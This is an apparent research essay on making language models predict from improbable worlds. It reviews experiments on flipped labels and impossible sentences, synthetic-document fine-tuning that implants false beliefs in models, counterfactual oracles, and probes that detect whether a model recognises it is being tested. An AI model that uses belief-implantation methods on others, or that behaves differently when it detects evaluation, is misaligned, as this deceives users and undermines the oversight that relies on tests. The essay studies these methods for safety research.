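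With 16 examples per label, text-davinci-002's average accuracy fell from 90.3 percent with normal labels to 22.5 percent with swapped ones, so it usually gave the swapped label. Smaller models barely changed their answers. The accuracy of the GPT-3 base models, including the largest, fell only to chance.

Wei and colleagues also compared base and post-trained versions of Google's PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. With all labels swapped, the base models' accuracy against the original labels fell as low as 31 percent. None of the post-trained versions, called Flan-PaLM, followed the swap more often than chance. Post-training seems to have strengthened their reliance on the labels' usual meanings. It doesn't always do so, since text-davinci-002 was also post-trained and followed the swap well.

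Flan-PaLM could learn a new rule from examples but had trouble when the rule contradicted one it had already learned. When the labels were the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", the post-trained 8-billion-parameter model beat its base version by 9.6 percentage points.

Later results make the size threshold less clear. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, giving them up to eight examples. The post-trained Llama 3.1 8B followed swapped labels for film reviews about 52 percent of the time. He reports an override rate of zero and concludes that models of this size can't override the meaning of labels. But he counts an override only when the answer matches both the true label and the swapped one, which always differ, so no model could score above zero. Accuracy on the sentiment tasks dropped by 5 to 10 points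 with one swapped example and by more than 40 with eight, so more examples might have had a larger effect.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model did learn swapped labels in financial news, but needed many more examples to do so than to take on a persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with just over a billion parameters could learn swapped labels on some tasks. Swapped labels are still harder to learn than normal ones. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with them.

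Following a swapped label also differs from adopting a false claim, because a model can learn that a document uses "positive" for bad reviews without predicting a world in which bad films are good. These experiments show that large models can pick up an unusual rule, but not what else a model would infer from an improbable headline.

### Why size can work in both directions

A larger model has stronger knowledge to set against the prompt, but it also gets more information out of the prompt. In terms of Bayes' rule, suppose that each example independently favours the unusual reading by a factor *r*. After *n* examples,

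odds of the unusual reading = prior odds × rⁿ.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small model starts with odds of 1 to 20 and each example multiplies them by 1.1. A large model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000, but each example multiplies them by 1.5.

| Examples | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.15% |
| 32 | 51% | 99.8% |

The large model resists a single example more strongly than the small one, but follows 32 examples more readily. This could explain why Longpre and colleagues found that larger models resisted one altered passage more, while Wei and colleagues found that they resisted 32 swapped labels less. The two experiments also differed in their models, tasks and training, so nobody has shown that the amount of evidence is the main reason. Varying the number of altered passages for base models of several sizes would test this.

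The mechanism inside the network is probably less orderly. Some researchers have identified attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) that seem to promote answers from either the prompt or memory. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that these heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly. A developer therefore can't rely on adjusting one such head to make a model use its prompt over its memory.

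Under the formula, a long, consistent document may shift a larger model's predictions more easily than a headline would. But the larger model will also make better use of any clues that a novelist or a prompter wrote the document, which makes the prompter's task harder.

### Impossible and merely improbable sentences

The theory of conditioning assumes that a model can compare very small probabilities sensibly. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested a simple version of this on base models. They compared the probabilities of sentences that differ in one word:

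- "The cure for the disease was discovered by the doctor" is possible and typical.
- Ending the sentence with "guest" makes it possible but odd.
- Ending it with "medication" makes it impossible, but the word fits the topic.
- Ending it with "stamp" makes it impossible, and the word has nothing to do with the topic.

The table shows how often three of the models gave the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one. Each comparison used 154 English sentence pairs, and guessing would give 50 percent.

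| Possible and impossible word | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral NeMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor" and "stamp" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "doctor" and "medication" | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| "guest" and "stamp" | 79% | 75% | 79% |
| "guest" and "medication" | 31% | 17% | 31% |

The models scored almost perfectly when the possible event was also typical. When the possible word was unrelated to the topic and the impossible word was related, they usually preferred the impossible sentence. Every base model tested in English scored below 50 percent on this comparison, and results in Mandarin were similar.

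Michaelov and colleagues followed ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through their training. Larger models got better at the easier comparisons, but performance on the hardest one never rose above chance at any size. The 14-million-parameter model finished at 30 percent on it and the 6.9-billion-parameter model at 28 percent.

These results don't prove that the models think medication can discover cures, because a text predictor estimates how often people write a sentence, which depends on word frequency and topic as well as on what can happen. Michaelov and colleagues found that more frequent words did raise a sentence's probability. But people have little reason to write either sentence, so an ideal predictor would have no obvious reason to prefer the impossible one so consistently. The study also tested only one kind of impossibility, in which an object does something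 only a living being can do.

Neither sentence is likely to appear in the training data, so training does little to correct errors of this kind. The same is true of improbable prompts. Suppose two sources are equally likely given such a prompt, but a model overestimates the likelihood of one tenfold and underestimates the other tenfold. It will then give the first source a probability of 99 percent. A prompter who relied on the model's probabilities to keep a condition above the probability floor could make a serious mistake.

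#### Information that the probabilities don't show

Probability may also be a poor measure of what a model knows about what is possible. *Shades of Zero* (2025) reports that people give impossible and inconceivable events the same near-zero likelihood but can still tell them apart. In *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), Lepori, Hu and colleagues looked for a similar distinction inside language models. Their examples include chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) and yesterday (inconceivable).

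They recorded a model's internal activity at the full stop of paired sentences from two categories and averaged the differences within pairs. This gave a direction in the model's internal space that separates the categories. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along that direction. They found the directions with one set of sentences and tested them on others, which included different kinds of impossibility and some of the sentence material that Michaelov and colleagues used.

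In models with at least 2 billion parameters, directions in their internal activity distinguished every pair of categories tested at least as well as sentence probability did, including on sentences designed to be misleading. Smaller models did worse. Models learned to separate inconceivable sentences from the rest first, and improbable sentences from impossible ones last. Lepori and colleagues also give preliminary evidence that changing a model's activity along these directions affects the text it writes.

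So increasing model size improves the internal distinction, even though it didn't correct the order of the probabilities in Michaelov and colleagues' hardest test. A model can represent an event as impossible and still predict the sentence that describes it, so a fluent continuation isn't good evidence that the model has accepted the prompt. The second response to a false claim would require this ability.

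### Base models and assistants trained to correct users

The evidence indicates that large base models can follow examples that contradict the usual meaning of words, and that the probabilities they give to odd sentences don't reliably separate the possible from the impossible. It doesn't establish that larger base models reject implausible claims more often. In Longpre and colleagues' experiment, larger fine-tuned T5 models did rely more on memory than smaller ones, but training them to answer questions from retrieved passages may have produced part of that effect.

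Only assistants have been shown to correct false premises often and explicitly. The gap between Qwen 3.5 and the larger DeepSeek V3.2 on BullshitBench suggests that this behavior depends heavily on how developers train the assistant. A high score on such a test therefore doesn't show that the assistant's base model would treat an improbable document as false.

Researchers could test base models of several sizes from one family on forum questions like those in *CREPE*. For each question, they would compare the total probability of many replies that correct the false premise with that of many replies that accept it. Repeating this with the same question on a quiz page and in a short story would show whether the model's response depends on the claim or on the kind of document. They would also need to ask about consequences of the premise that the question doesn't mention, since a model could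 produce a reply that accepts the premise while still representing it as false.

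## Experiments on making unlikely claims believable

To get a model to predict from an unlikely situation, a prompter can try to make the situation more believable. The easiest methods change only the prompt. The prompter can make it more convincing, add supporting evidence, approach the claim in steps, or give the unlikely event an innocent cause. Other methods change the training data, by labelling every document with its source or by adding documents written as if the claim were true.

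Experiments have tested only some of these methods. A convincing prompt can get an assistant to apply a false claim widely, but the assistant often drops the claim when challenged. Further training makes an assistant hold plausible false claims much more firmly, for reasons that fit poorly with the idea that a model takes into account where its text came from.

### Convincing prompts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how firmly a model holds a false claim, using the post-trained Llama 3.3 70B and 24 claims of four kinds:

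| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Egregious: contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle: a plausible technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the cutoff: a false recent event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| After the cutoff: nothing in the training data contradicts it | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |

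For each claim, they had Claude write 20 system prompts, each as convincing as possible, and kept the most effective. They then gave the model tasks that depended on the claim without stating it. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model had to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false temperature.

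With the best prompt, Llama usually gave answers that fitted the false claim, even on questions several steps removed from it. The main exception was practical tasks involving egregious claims. This is encouraging for conditioning, which depends on such inferences.

The results were much worse when Slocum and colleagues challenged the prompted model, which often abandoned the claim. In one test, they told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, Claude argued against the claim over four turns of conversation. The researchers concluded that the prompt hadn't changed the model's underlying belief.

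That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. A reader who accepts a claim only because a document makes it should become less confident when told the document is wrong. But when Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a claim was true, it also did well on direct questions and badly under scrutiny. The convincing prompts may therefore have produced more elaborate pretending.

The presentation of the claim made a difference. Pasting a description of the false world into the system prompt worked worse than using Claude's best prompt. Adding 20 example exchanges, eight of them supporting the claim, fell in between. Some of the advantage of Claude's prompts must come from choosing the best of 20, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of a realistic format. They also all used system prompts, which an assistant has learned to treat as instructions, and none gave a base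 model a complete document.

The claims set after the cutoff are a weak test of unlikely futures. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and wrote false versions in which they didn't happen. The false versions were therefore fairly plausible, and the unmodified model already tended to favour them. A prompter who wants a model to predict from a world with a surprising breakthrough needs it to accept an event to which it would normally assign a low probability.

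#### Evidence that supports other evidence

Several consistent reports should be more convincing than one, unless a single person could easily have produced them all, as with the faked address and byline in the earlier example. Suppose a prompt contains one report of an event, and four more are added. If each added report is ten times less likely when the event didn't happen, and the reports are independent, the four multiply the odds of the event by 10,000. But if someone who invented the first report would add the other four half the time, the four only double the odds.

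Experiments with contradictory passages show that real models respond to the form of evidence, since assistants followed fluent supplied text far more often than text with one swapped name. These experiments don't show whether models give less weight to five reports from one apparent source than to five from independent sources. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same five reports twice, once under the names of five news agencies and once as copies of a single agency's report. A model that weighs sources should find the copies less convincing.

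### Approaching a claim in steps

A prompter could also lead up to an unlikely claim gradually. Instead of announcing a solution to alignment, the prompt might describe a large research grant, then a new institute, a promising theory, a successful test of the theory, and finally the solution. Suppose that each step has a probability of 1/10 given the ones before it. By the chain rule of probability,

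P(A₁, …, A₅) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(A₅ | A₁, …, A₄) = (1/10)⁵ = 1/100,000.

The gradual approach doesn't help with an ideal predictor, because the whole story is as improbable as a single event with a probability of 1/100,000. The steps can even make the condition less probable. If all routes to a solution had a total probability of 1/1,000, describing this one would make the condition 100 times less probable than simply announcing the solution. The detail helps only if a rival source of the text would have trouble supplying it, and a novelist can write a gradual story as easily as a sudden one.

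Jermyn suggests delaying AI before exploring stranger histories. Unlike a story of steady scientific progress, a delay weakens the rival explanation by making it less likely that anybody builds a dangerous AI.

Presenting an unlikely claim in steps could still work on a model that is not an ideal reasoner. Such a model might reject any statement with a probability below 1/100 given the text so far, and otherwise accept it and move on. It would then reject the sudden announcement but accept all five steps. People can make a similar mistake with a long argument in which every step sounds reasonable.

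Some indirect evidence suggests that models stick to a position once they have stated it. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on false claims, then asked it to reason critically about them at various lengths. The model changed sides while reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases, and longer reasoning didn't consistently weaken the false claims. But the training had already established those claims, so the experiment doesn't show that a sequence of small steps in a prompt would do the same.

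No known experiment compares prompts that introduce an unlikely claim gradually with prompts that introduce it suddenly. A fair test would use three prompts of equal length that end with the same claim. One would lead up to the claim with five dated reports, one would give the same reports in shuffled order, and one would put unrelated news before the claim. Shuffling dated reports should make little difference to an ideal predictor. If the chronological prompt worked much better, the probability the model assigns to each report would probably depend mainly on the report before it.

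### Unlikely events with an innocent cause

Another approach is to choose an unlikely event whose cause reveals almost nothing about the rest of the world. The idea has a precedent in designs for *oracles*, AI systems that only answer questions.

An oracle that earns a reward for accurate predictions may have an incentive to influence what happens. If it can choose its wording freely, it may give an answer that makes itself come true when people read it. Armstrong and O'Rorke's design for a *counterfactual oracle*, in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), removes this incentive. After the oracle has chosen its answer, a subsystem occasionally triggers an *erasure event*, which hides the answer from everybody. An automatic process scores the oracle only in those cases, by comparing the hidden answer with what happened. If *F* is the quantity in question and *E* is the erasure, the best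 answer is

E(F | E),

the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer. People read the answer in the other cases, but those don't affect the score.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents a question-answering AI, or oracle, using two linked worlds: the actual world and a counterfactual one where nobody reads the answer. The oracle's reward depends only on the counterfactual world, so it can't increase its reward by changing the actual world. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the answer is erased only in the model the system uses for planning.

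If a random device triggers an erasure, the erasure gives the oracle no evidence about politics, science or anything else, even if it is rare. A brilliant alignment paper published today is also rare, but it could be evidence that a hidden AI wrote it.

A prompter could try to make an unlikely claim believable by attributing it to a random draw. Suppose a foundation publicly commits to a draw with a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing an enormous grant for alignment research. The prompter then conditions on the grant having been released and asks for the research that followed. The draw already explains the money, so the model doesn't have to infer an unusual political movement or a secret AI.

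The draw also has a known probability, so users are less likely to misjudge the probability the model assigns to the condition than they might be if the condition were a nuclear war. But the model could still assign some probability to the draw being unfair.

This doubt limits how unlikely the draw can be. If the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to somebody rigging the draw to release the grant, and a fair draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing it, then after a release the model should assign about 91 percent probability to rigging. If the fair draw had a 1 in 10 chance, that probability would be only about 1 percent. An innocent cause therefore doesn't remove the probability floor, because it has to be likelier than every way of faking or arranging the same result, including arrangement by whoever might be running a simulation.

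This case differs from the oracle in two more ways. First, erasures really happen, and the scoring system checks the oracle's answers when they do, so training can correct the oracle's mistakes about them. A text predictor has only a written claim that the draw was successful, which somebody could have made up. Second, the draw changes only the resources people have. It can pay for research but can't make it succeed, so conditioning on the research succeeding would bring back most of the original improbability.

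*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* warns that if people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle may predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. The question should then be about E(F | E₁, E₂), where both answers stay hidden. Similarly, hiding one predictor's output in the imagined world helps little if the researchers there would consult another predictor.

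### Labels for source and date

Hubinger and colleagues propose labeling each training document with its true web address and date. A prompter could then use a label to ask for an Alignment Forum page from 2050. Because the labels would always have been accurate during training, unlike dates in the text itself, the model should be less likely to treat the page as a present-day text written as if it came from the future.

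They would ideally insert the labels at random points in documents, with the address and date in random order, an idea they credit to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. A model trained on this data would learn to predict the label from the text before it, as well as the text from the label. Anybody could then interrupt a prompt with the marker that opens a label and read off the probabilities the model gives to different sources:

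P(source, date | text so far).

This would directly measure the posterior over labelled sources. A researcher could add a news address to an invented headline, as in the earlier worked example, and see how far the probabilities shift. The readout would still cover only the kinds of source that appear in the labels. For example, a novel and a news report could have the same address, and a hidden AI wouldn't have its own label.

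The model might also infer that a label is wrong, since large collections always contain mistakes. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want developers to commit to labelling all training data as accurately as they can, visibly enough that the model never learns to expect deliberate mislabelling. They think prompters could still use invented labels when running the model, provided it has a fixed camera and so predicts only what the collection process would record.

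#### Pretraining experiments

Keskar and colleagues used labels of this sort in 2019 to control the style of generated text. More recent experiments mostly test whether labels make training more efficient.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90 percent of training. They left the domain names out for the last 10 percent so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way averaged 56.7 percent on ten standard tests after 160 billion tokens. A model trained without domain names averaged 55.7 percent after the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to match the first model. Each comparison relied on a single training run.

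The labels also affected what the finished model wrote. On common-sense questions, with no examples in the prompt, it scored 54.7 percent with no address, 53.6 percent after the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and 60.9 percent after the address of a trivia site. It was much less likely to write toxic text when the prompt started with the Wikipedia address. An ordinary model changed in the same direction, but less.

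Invented addresses also helped. Gao and colleagues made up an address for each test, including www.factquizmaster.com, and the labelled model's average rose from 56.7 to 57.2 percent, while the ordinary model's hardly changed. An address evidently didn't have to be in the labelled model's training data, and the model probably used the familiar words in it. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a prompt to mention a site that doesn't exist yet. It also suggests that the model wasn't using the address to check whether a page could be genuine.

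These experiments leave out the part of the proposal most relevant to belief. Gao and colleagues didn't train the model to predict the labels, because doing so slightly hurt its performance in preliminary experiments. The model therefore never learned to infer an address from a text, so nobody could use it to identify a text's source. The labels also contained no dates.

Other researchers have found limits to the performance gains. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary one trained on 100 billion, but that labels for quality or topic didn't speed up training. Gao and colleagues had some success with topics generated by a model. Their results with scrambled addresses suggest that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

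*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages to show that training with labels can make a model worse at inferring a text's hidden properties when it has little text to go on. This is plausibly because a model that always receives the source has less need to infer it. A label might influence such a model more easily, since the model would be worse at detecting that the text doesn't match. The model might also be worse at inferring the unstated facts that make a condition useful.

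None of this work tests whether a future date in a label makes a model predict the future. Researchers could train a small model on labelled pages dated up to 2020, then run the whole-document test described earlier with 2023 in the label. Adding a conflicting date to the text would show whether the label or the text has more influence.

#### Training in order of time

Labels may not be enough if the model has learned that its data always stops at a certain date. Hubinger and colleagues think a model should at least be uncertain about when its data ends. Developers often train a model on data up to one year and later fine-tune it on newer data, so a page from after the original cutoff could plausibly appear.

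A model trained on documents in chronological order would routinely predict text written after everything it had already been trained on, but only slightly after. Hubinger and colleagues hope that developers could get around these small time gaps by starting with a model that reliably predicts a minute ahead and extending it from there. The DatedGPT models don't test this idea, because each was trained on all its data as a single collection with a yearly cutoff.

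### Training on documents that presuppose the claim

*Synthetic document fine-tuning* changes what a model has learned so that the claim no longer contradicts it. Slocum and colleagues adapted a method for this that researchers at Anthropic published in 2025. First, they write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. A language model then comes up with types of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, writes thousands of examples, and revises them. Finally, the team trains an assistant to predict these documents.

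For each claim, Slocum and colleagues trained the model on 40,000 invented documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Each invented document began with a special tag that the model wasn't trained to predict. Without the web pages and the tag, the trained model tended to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions.

The trained models did about as well as prompted ones on indirect consequences and much better when the claims were challenged. They kept most claims when told to reason from first principles, and in debates with another model they often argued for them. This did not hold for egregious claims. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a passage. Training therefore seems to have taught the model the claim for some purposes without fully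 replacing its earlier knowledge.

Training makes a false claim easier for a model to believe, but the most improbable claims remain the hardest. Slocum and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure the probability that the model, before this training, assigned to answers that fitted the false claim. This probability explained about 60 percent of the variation between claims on most of their tests. It was a better predictor than the model's ratings of each claim's plausibility on a scale from 1 to 10.

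Across several families of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, training instilled the false claims at least as firmly in larger models as in smaller ones. By contrast, Longpre and colleagues found that larger models relied more on memory when given one altered passage. Training on thousands of documents updates the model's weights and is a much stronger intervention than supplying a single passage.

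#### Consistency, realism and credibility

Slocum and colleagues varied the documents to find out which features mattered. They began with documents that contradicted the invented world, referred to it vaguely, and contained obvious signs that a machine wrote them, such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent with that world or stating the claim more clearly helped a lot, while making them look realistic helped much less.

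The researchers produced versions of the documents that cited famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and found no clear difference in how well they worked. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Variety was more important. When the researchers generated the same total of 40,000 documents from more kinds of instructions, the model applied the claim much more widely, though its direct answers hardly changed.

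An ideal predictor should take into account who makes a claim, so these results are strange. Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Some versions explained exactly which parts were false, and another attributed the document to "Makebelievistan". When asked, the models easily identified such documents as untrustworthy, but training on them still implanted all but the egregious claims almost as well as before.

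Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) describe the same effect in *Negation Neglect*. In their experiments, fine-tuning on documents that flag a claim as false makes models believe the claim.

Under the theory that a model infers the source of a text, the notice should have confined the claim to documents that carry the notice. The model would learn that pages from Makebelievistan describe cakes baked at 450°F, but would still give the true temperature elsewhere. Fine-tuning apparently works differently from reading a prompt and weighing its origin, because it adjusts the weights to make the documents more predictable, and nothing forces those adjustments to apply only after a notice.

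In one version of the experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt described the claim as false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they later removed the system prompt, the model no longer acted on the claim. They suggest that the training had changed how the model plays a role rather than how it normally answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of a document reduced the model's belief in the claim but didn't eliminate it, so the conversational format also mattered.

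Training works even when the documents are not perfectly disguised as real, but it is risky for a prompter to depend on this. A reader in the online discussion of *Negation Neglect* argued that synthetic document fine-tuning seems to work for surprising reasons and is therefore less likely to keep working on future models. A model that learned to discount untrustworthy training documents would have plenty of clues. For example, Slocum and colleagues found that their documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages. Asking the trained models whether they had any surprising beliefs often revealed the false claim.

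The method also leaves much of the inference to the researchers. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of the year might change, and the researchers have to work out whether it would when they describe the invented world. Conditioning is supposed to save the prompter this work by having the model infer what else would be true. Developers could use the same method to teach a model that somebody solved alignment in 2030, but the documents couldn't contain the solution, so a model asked for it would probably make one up.

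### One model for many claims

Training a separate model for every claim is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to accept any claim that appears between special tags in its system prompt. Each training example consisted of a tagged claim followed by a document that treated the claim as true. Some of the claims were in fact true, so that the model wouldn't learn to associate the tags with falsehood. Sutradhar and Roger then tested the model on claims outside its training data.

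This training comes closer than ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning to teaching a model how to treat a condition. It rewards predicting what would follow if the claim were true, not what a prompter would type next.

Sutradhar and Roger counted an answer as a success only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the tag or the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B succeeded 9 percent of the time. The rate rose to 65 percent after training on 100 claims and 86 percent after training on 10,000. Adding more documents about the same claims helped less. In a separate experiment with 40 claims, going from 100 to 500 documents per claim raised the rate only from 28 to 32 percent. Models also acted on claims more often when the claims were written in a narrative style.

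When answering questions about consequences or making rough estimates, the model used most kinds of claim nearly as often as models trained on one claim each. It gave in more often than they did when a user insisted that reliable sources contradicted the claim. It was better at telling real places and organisations from invented ones, which suggests that teaching a model to depend on a tag damages its other knowledge less.

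A second round of training rewarded the model for acting on the claim without citing the prompt. Success rates rose on several tests, but Sutradhar and Roger note that this makes their main measure less reliable, because the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the tag. The held-out claims also came from the same generator as the training claims. Training on more claims still raised success rates on false claims from two public collections, but the rates were lower.

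Claims about events after the training cutoff, such as the invented claim that Jupiter's Great Red Spot disappeared in December 2026, remained a weak point on every test. The trained models often attributed such events to the prompt, which Sutradhar and Roger explain by the models' lack of earlier knowledge about them. A model can mistake a false baking temperature for something it learned from a cookbook, but it can't have learned about an event from after its data ends, so it is right to attribute the claim to the prompt.

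## Measuring which world a model has inferred

Suppose a base model continues a news article dated March 2031 with two sensible paragraphs about a new tram line. A journalist in 2031 could have written them, but so could a novelist, or a journalist in 2023 whose article was misdated. A single fluent continuation is consistent with all three, so it is weak evidence of which one the model inferred.

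An ideal predictor usually spreads its probability over several possible sources, so the quantity to measure is P(source | prompt). Researchers can estimate this from a model's outputs or look for it in the model's internal activity. In most published work they look at internal activity, usually to find out whether the model recognises a test rather than whether it treats a document as fiction.

### Sampling many continuations

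The simplest method is to draw a few hundred continuations at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and sort them into news, fiction, prompts and so on. If 9 percent of an ideal predictor's continuations are news reports, it gave news reports a probability of about 9 percent. With 200 samples, the standard error is about 2 percentage points.

Detecting rare sources takes many more samples. If none of 200 continuations comes from a given source, that source's probability could still be as high as 1.5 percent (at 95 percent confidence). To rule out a 0.1 percent chance of a hostile AI author, a prompter would need about 3,000 samples and a way to recognise that author's text. This method would not detect an AI that imitates a human researcher well, however many samples the prompter draws.

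Sorting errors also matter most for rare sources. Suppose 2 percent of the continuations are fiction and the rest are news, and a classifier catches all the fiction but mislabels 5 percent of the news as fiction. It then labels about 7 percent of the continuations as fiction, and most of those are news. Researchers can correct for this by measuring the classifier's error rates on texts whose source they know.

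Longer continuations are easier to classify, but they give the model more chances to make mistakes that turn a news report into a story, as janus described with GPT-3. The result then reflects those mistakes as well as the original prompt.

### Asking for the source

A researcher could instead add a line such as "This article first appeared in" and read off the probabilities of the next words. This needs only one model run per line, and it can work even when two sources would write the same paragraphs. The researcher has to add up the probabilities of all answers of the same kind, as the "AI writer" example showed.

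The added line is also evidence about the source. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to news and fiction after the article. If one news article in 10 ends with such a line, but only one story in 100, adding the line raises the probability of news to 91 percent. Comparing the answers for the same article under two dates would cancel much of this bias.

Questions to an assistant can change its reading even more. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) points out that asking "Does this look like a test?" already suggests a test. The answers can also differ from what the model mentions unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5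 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. However, Opus 4.6 brought up the possibility unprompted 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5. Neither measure establishes what the models had inferred while working.

### Comparing two kinds of continuation

A third method uses lines that one source would write much more often than another. The *likelihood ratio* of a line is its probability under one source divided by its probability under the other.

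Take the article dated 2031, and suppose that only news and fiction could explain it. At the end of a paragraph, the researcher adds up the model's probabilities for many lines that typically close a news agency's report, such as reporting credits. The researcher does the same for lines that typically open a new scene in a story. Both totals are also needed for texts of known origin. With invented numbers, the results might be:

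| Text | Reporting credits | Scene openings |
|---|---|---|
| Real news from before the cutoff | 2% | 0.01% |
| Stories that begin like news reports | 0.02% | 1% |
| Article dated 2031 | 0.2% | 0.9% |

A reporting credit favours news by 100 to 1, and a scene opening favours fiction by 100 to 1. If *x* is the probability of news for the 2031 article, then the credits give

2x + 0.02(1 − x) = 0.2, so x ≈ 0.09,

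and the scene openings give

0.01x + 1(1 − x) = 0.9, so x ≈ 0.10.

The model therefore gives news a probability of 9 or 10 percent. Comparing 0.2 with 0.9 directly would give 18 percent, which is too high because reporting credits are twice as common in news as scene openings are in stories.

Because there are two equations for one unknown, we can also check whether news and fiction account for all the probability. Suppose the article had given 0.1 percent for credits and 0.5 percent for scene openings. Solving for the two sources separately gives 4.5 percent for news and 50 percent for fiction, which leaves about 45 percent unexplained. The remainder could belong to a source that produces neither kind of line, such as a person typing a prompt.

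The reference texts must closely resemble the article. A story that imitates a news report is more likely than other stories to include a reporting credit, so ordinary short stories would make a poor comparison. A credit also can't distinguish a real 2031 page from a 2023 page with a misprinted date. For that, the researcher needs lines that differ in facts or verb tense, as in the whole-document test proposed earlier. In the closest published example, van Adrichem and colleagues compared individual whole sentences, not documents, in the past and present tense.

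### Linear probes and interventions

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called its *activation*. A *linear probe* uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict some property of the text. A common way to build one, which Lepori and colleagues used for impossible events, is to subtract the average activation of one group of texts from that of another. The result is a direction, and a new text's score is how far its activation lies along that direction.

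Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC. For a probe that detects tests, this is the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A good score shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes the two groups, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can *steer* the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations, or copy part of an activation from one run into another, as in the experiment on years and verb tense. If the output changes as predicted, that is causal evidence that the model uses the information.

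#### Reading whole statements

Most probes detect one property, but Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, recovered complete statements such as "Greg is a nurse". They used Tulu 2 13B, a post-trained version of Llama 2, and passages about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. Four probes identified the names, countries, occupations and foods.

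To determine who lived where, they used an earlier finding that the activations for a name and its attributes have matching components. They located these components in a 50-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional activations and paired each attribute with the name that matched it best.

The probes were built using only simple template sentences. The table shows how often the probes and the model's own answers to questions each got all six facts in a passage right.

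| Passage | Probes | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 97% | 100% |
| Short stories | 55% | 93% |
| Stories translated into Spanish | 26% | 40% |
| Templates, after "Always answer the opposite" | 98% | 7% |
| Short stories, after the same instruction | 55% | 4% |
| Spanish, after fine-tuning the model to answer wrongly | 9% | 0% |

When Feng and colleagues replaced the space they had found with a random 50-dimensional one, the probes never got a whole passage right. In a causal test, they swapped the matching component between two names, and the model answered as if the two people had swapped attributes.

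The instruction to answer the opposite made the model's answers inaccurate but didn't change the probes' accuracy. A model can therefore represent a passage correctly while writing something that contradicts it, which is a good reason not to rely on its answers alone.

These probes recover what the passage states, but they don't show whether the model treats it as true. "Greg is a nurse" should produce the same result in a novel and in a hospital's staff list. The researchers also had to choose 14 to 60 possible answers of each kind in advance. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the method as far from open-ended, since it can't produce statements nobody anticipated. A prompter worried about unintended explanations would need a method that can produce such statements.

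### Probes for recognising tests

One unintended reading of a prompt is that somebody wrote it to test a model. Nguyen and colleagues examined whether Llama 3.3 70B, a post-trained model, internally distinguishes tests from deployment. They built their preferred probe from questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", each paired once with "yes" and once with "no". They then tested the probe on prompts from a public dataset of test and deployment situations.

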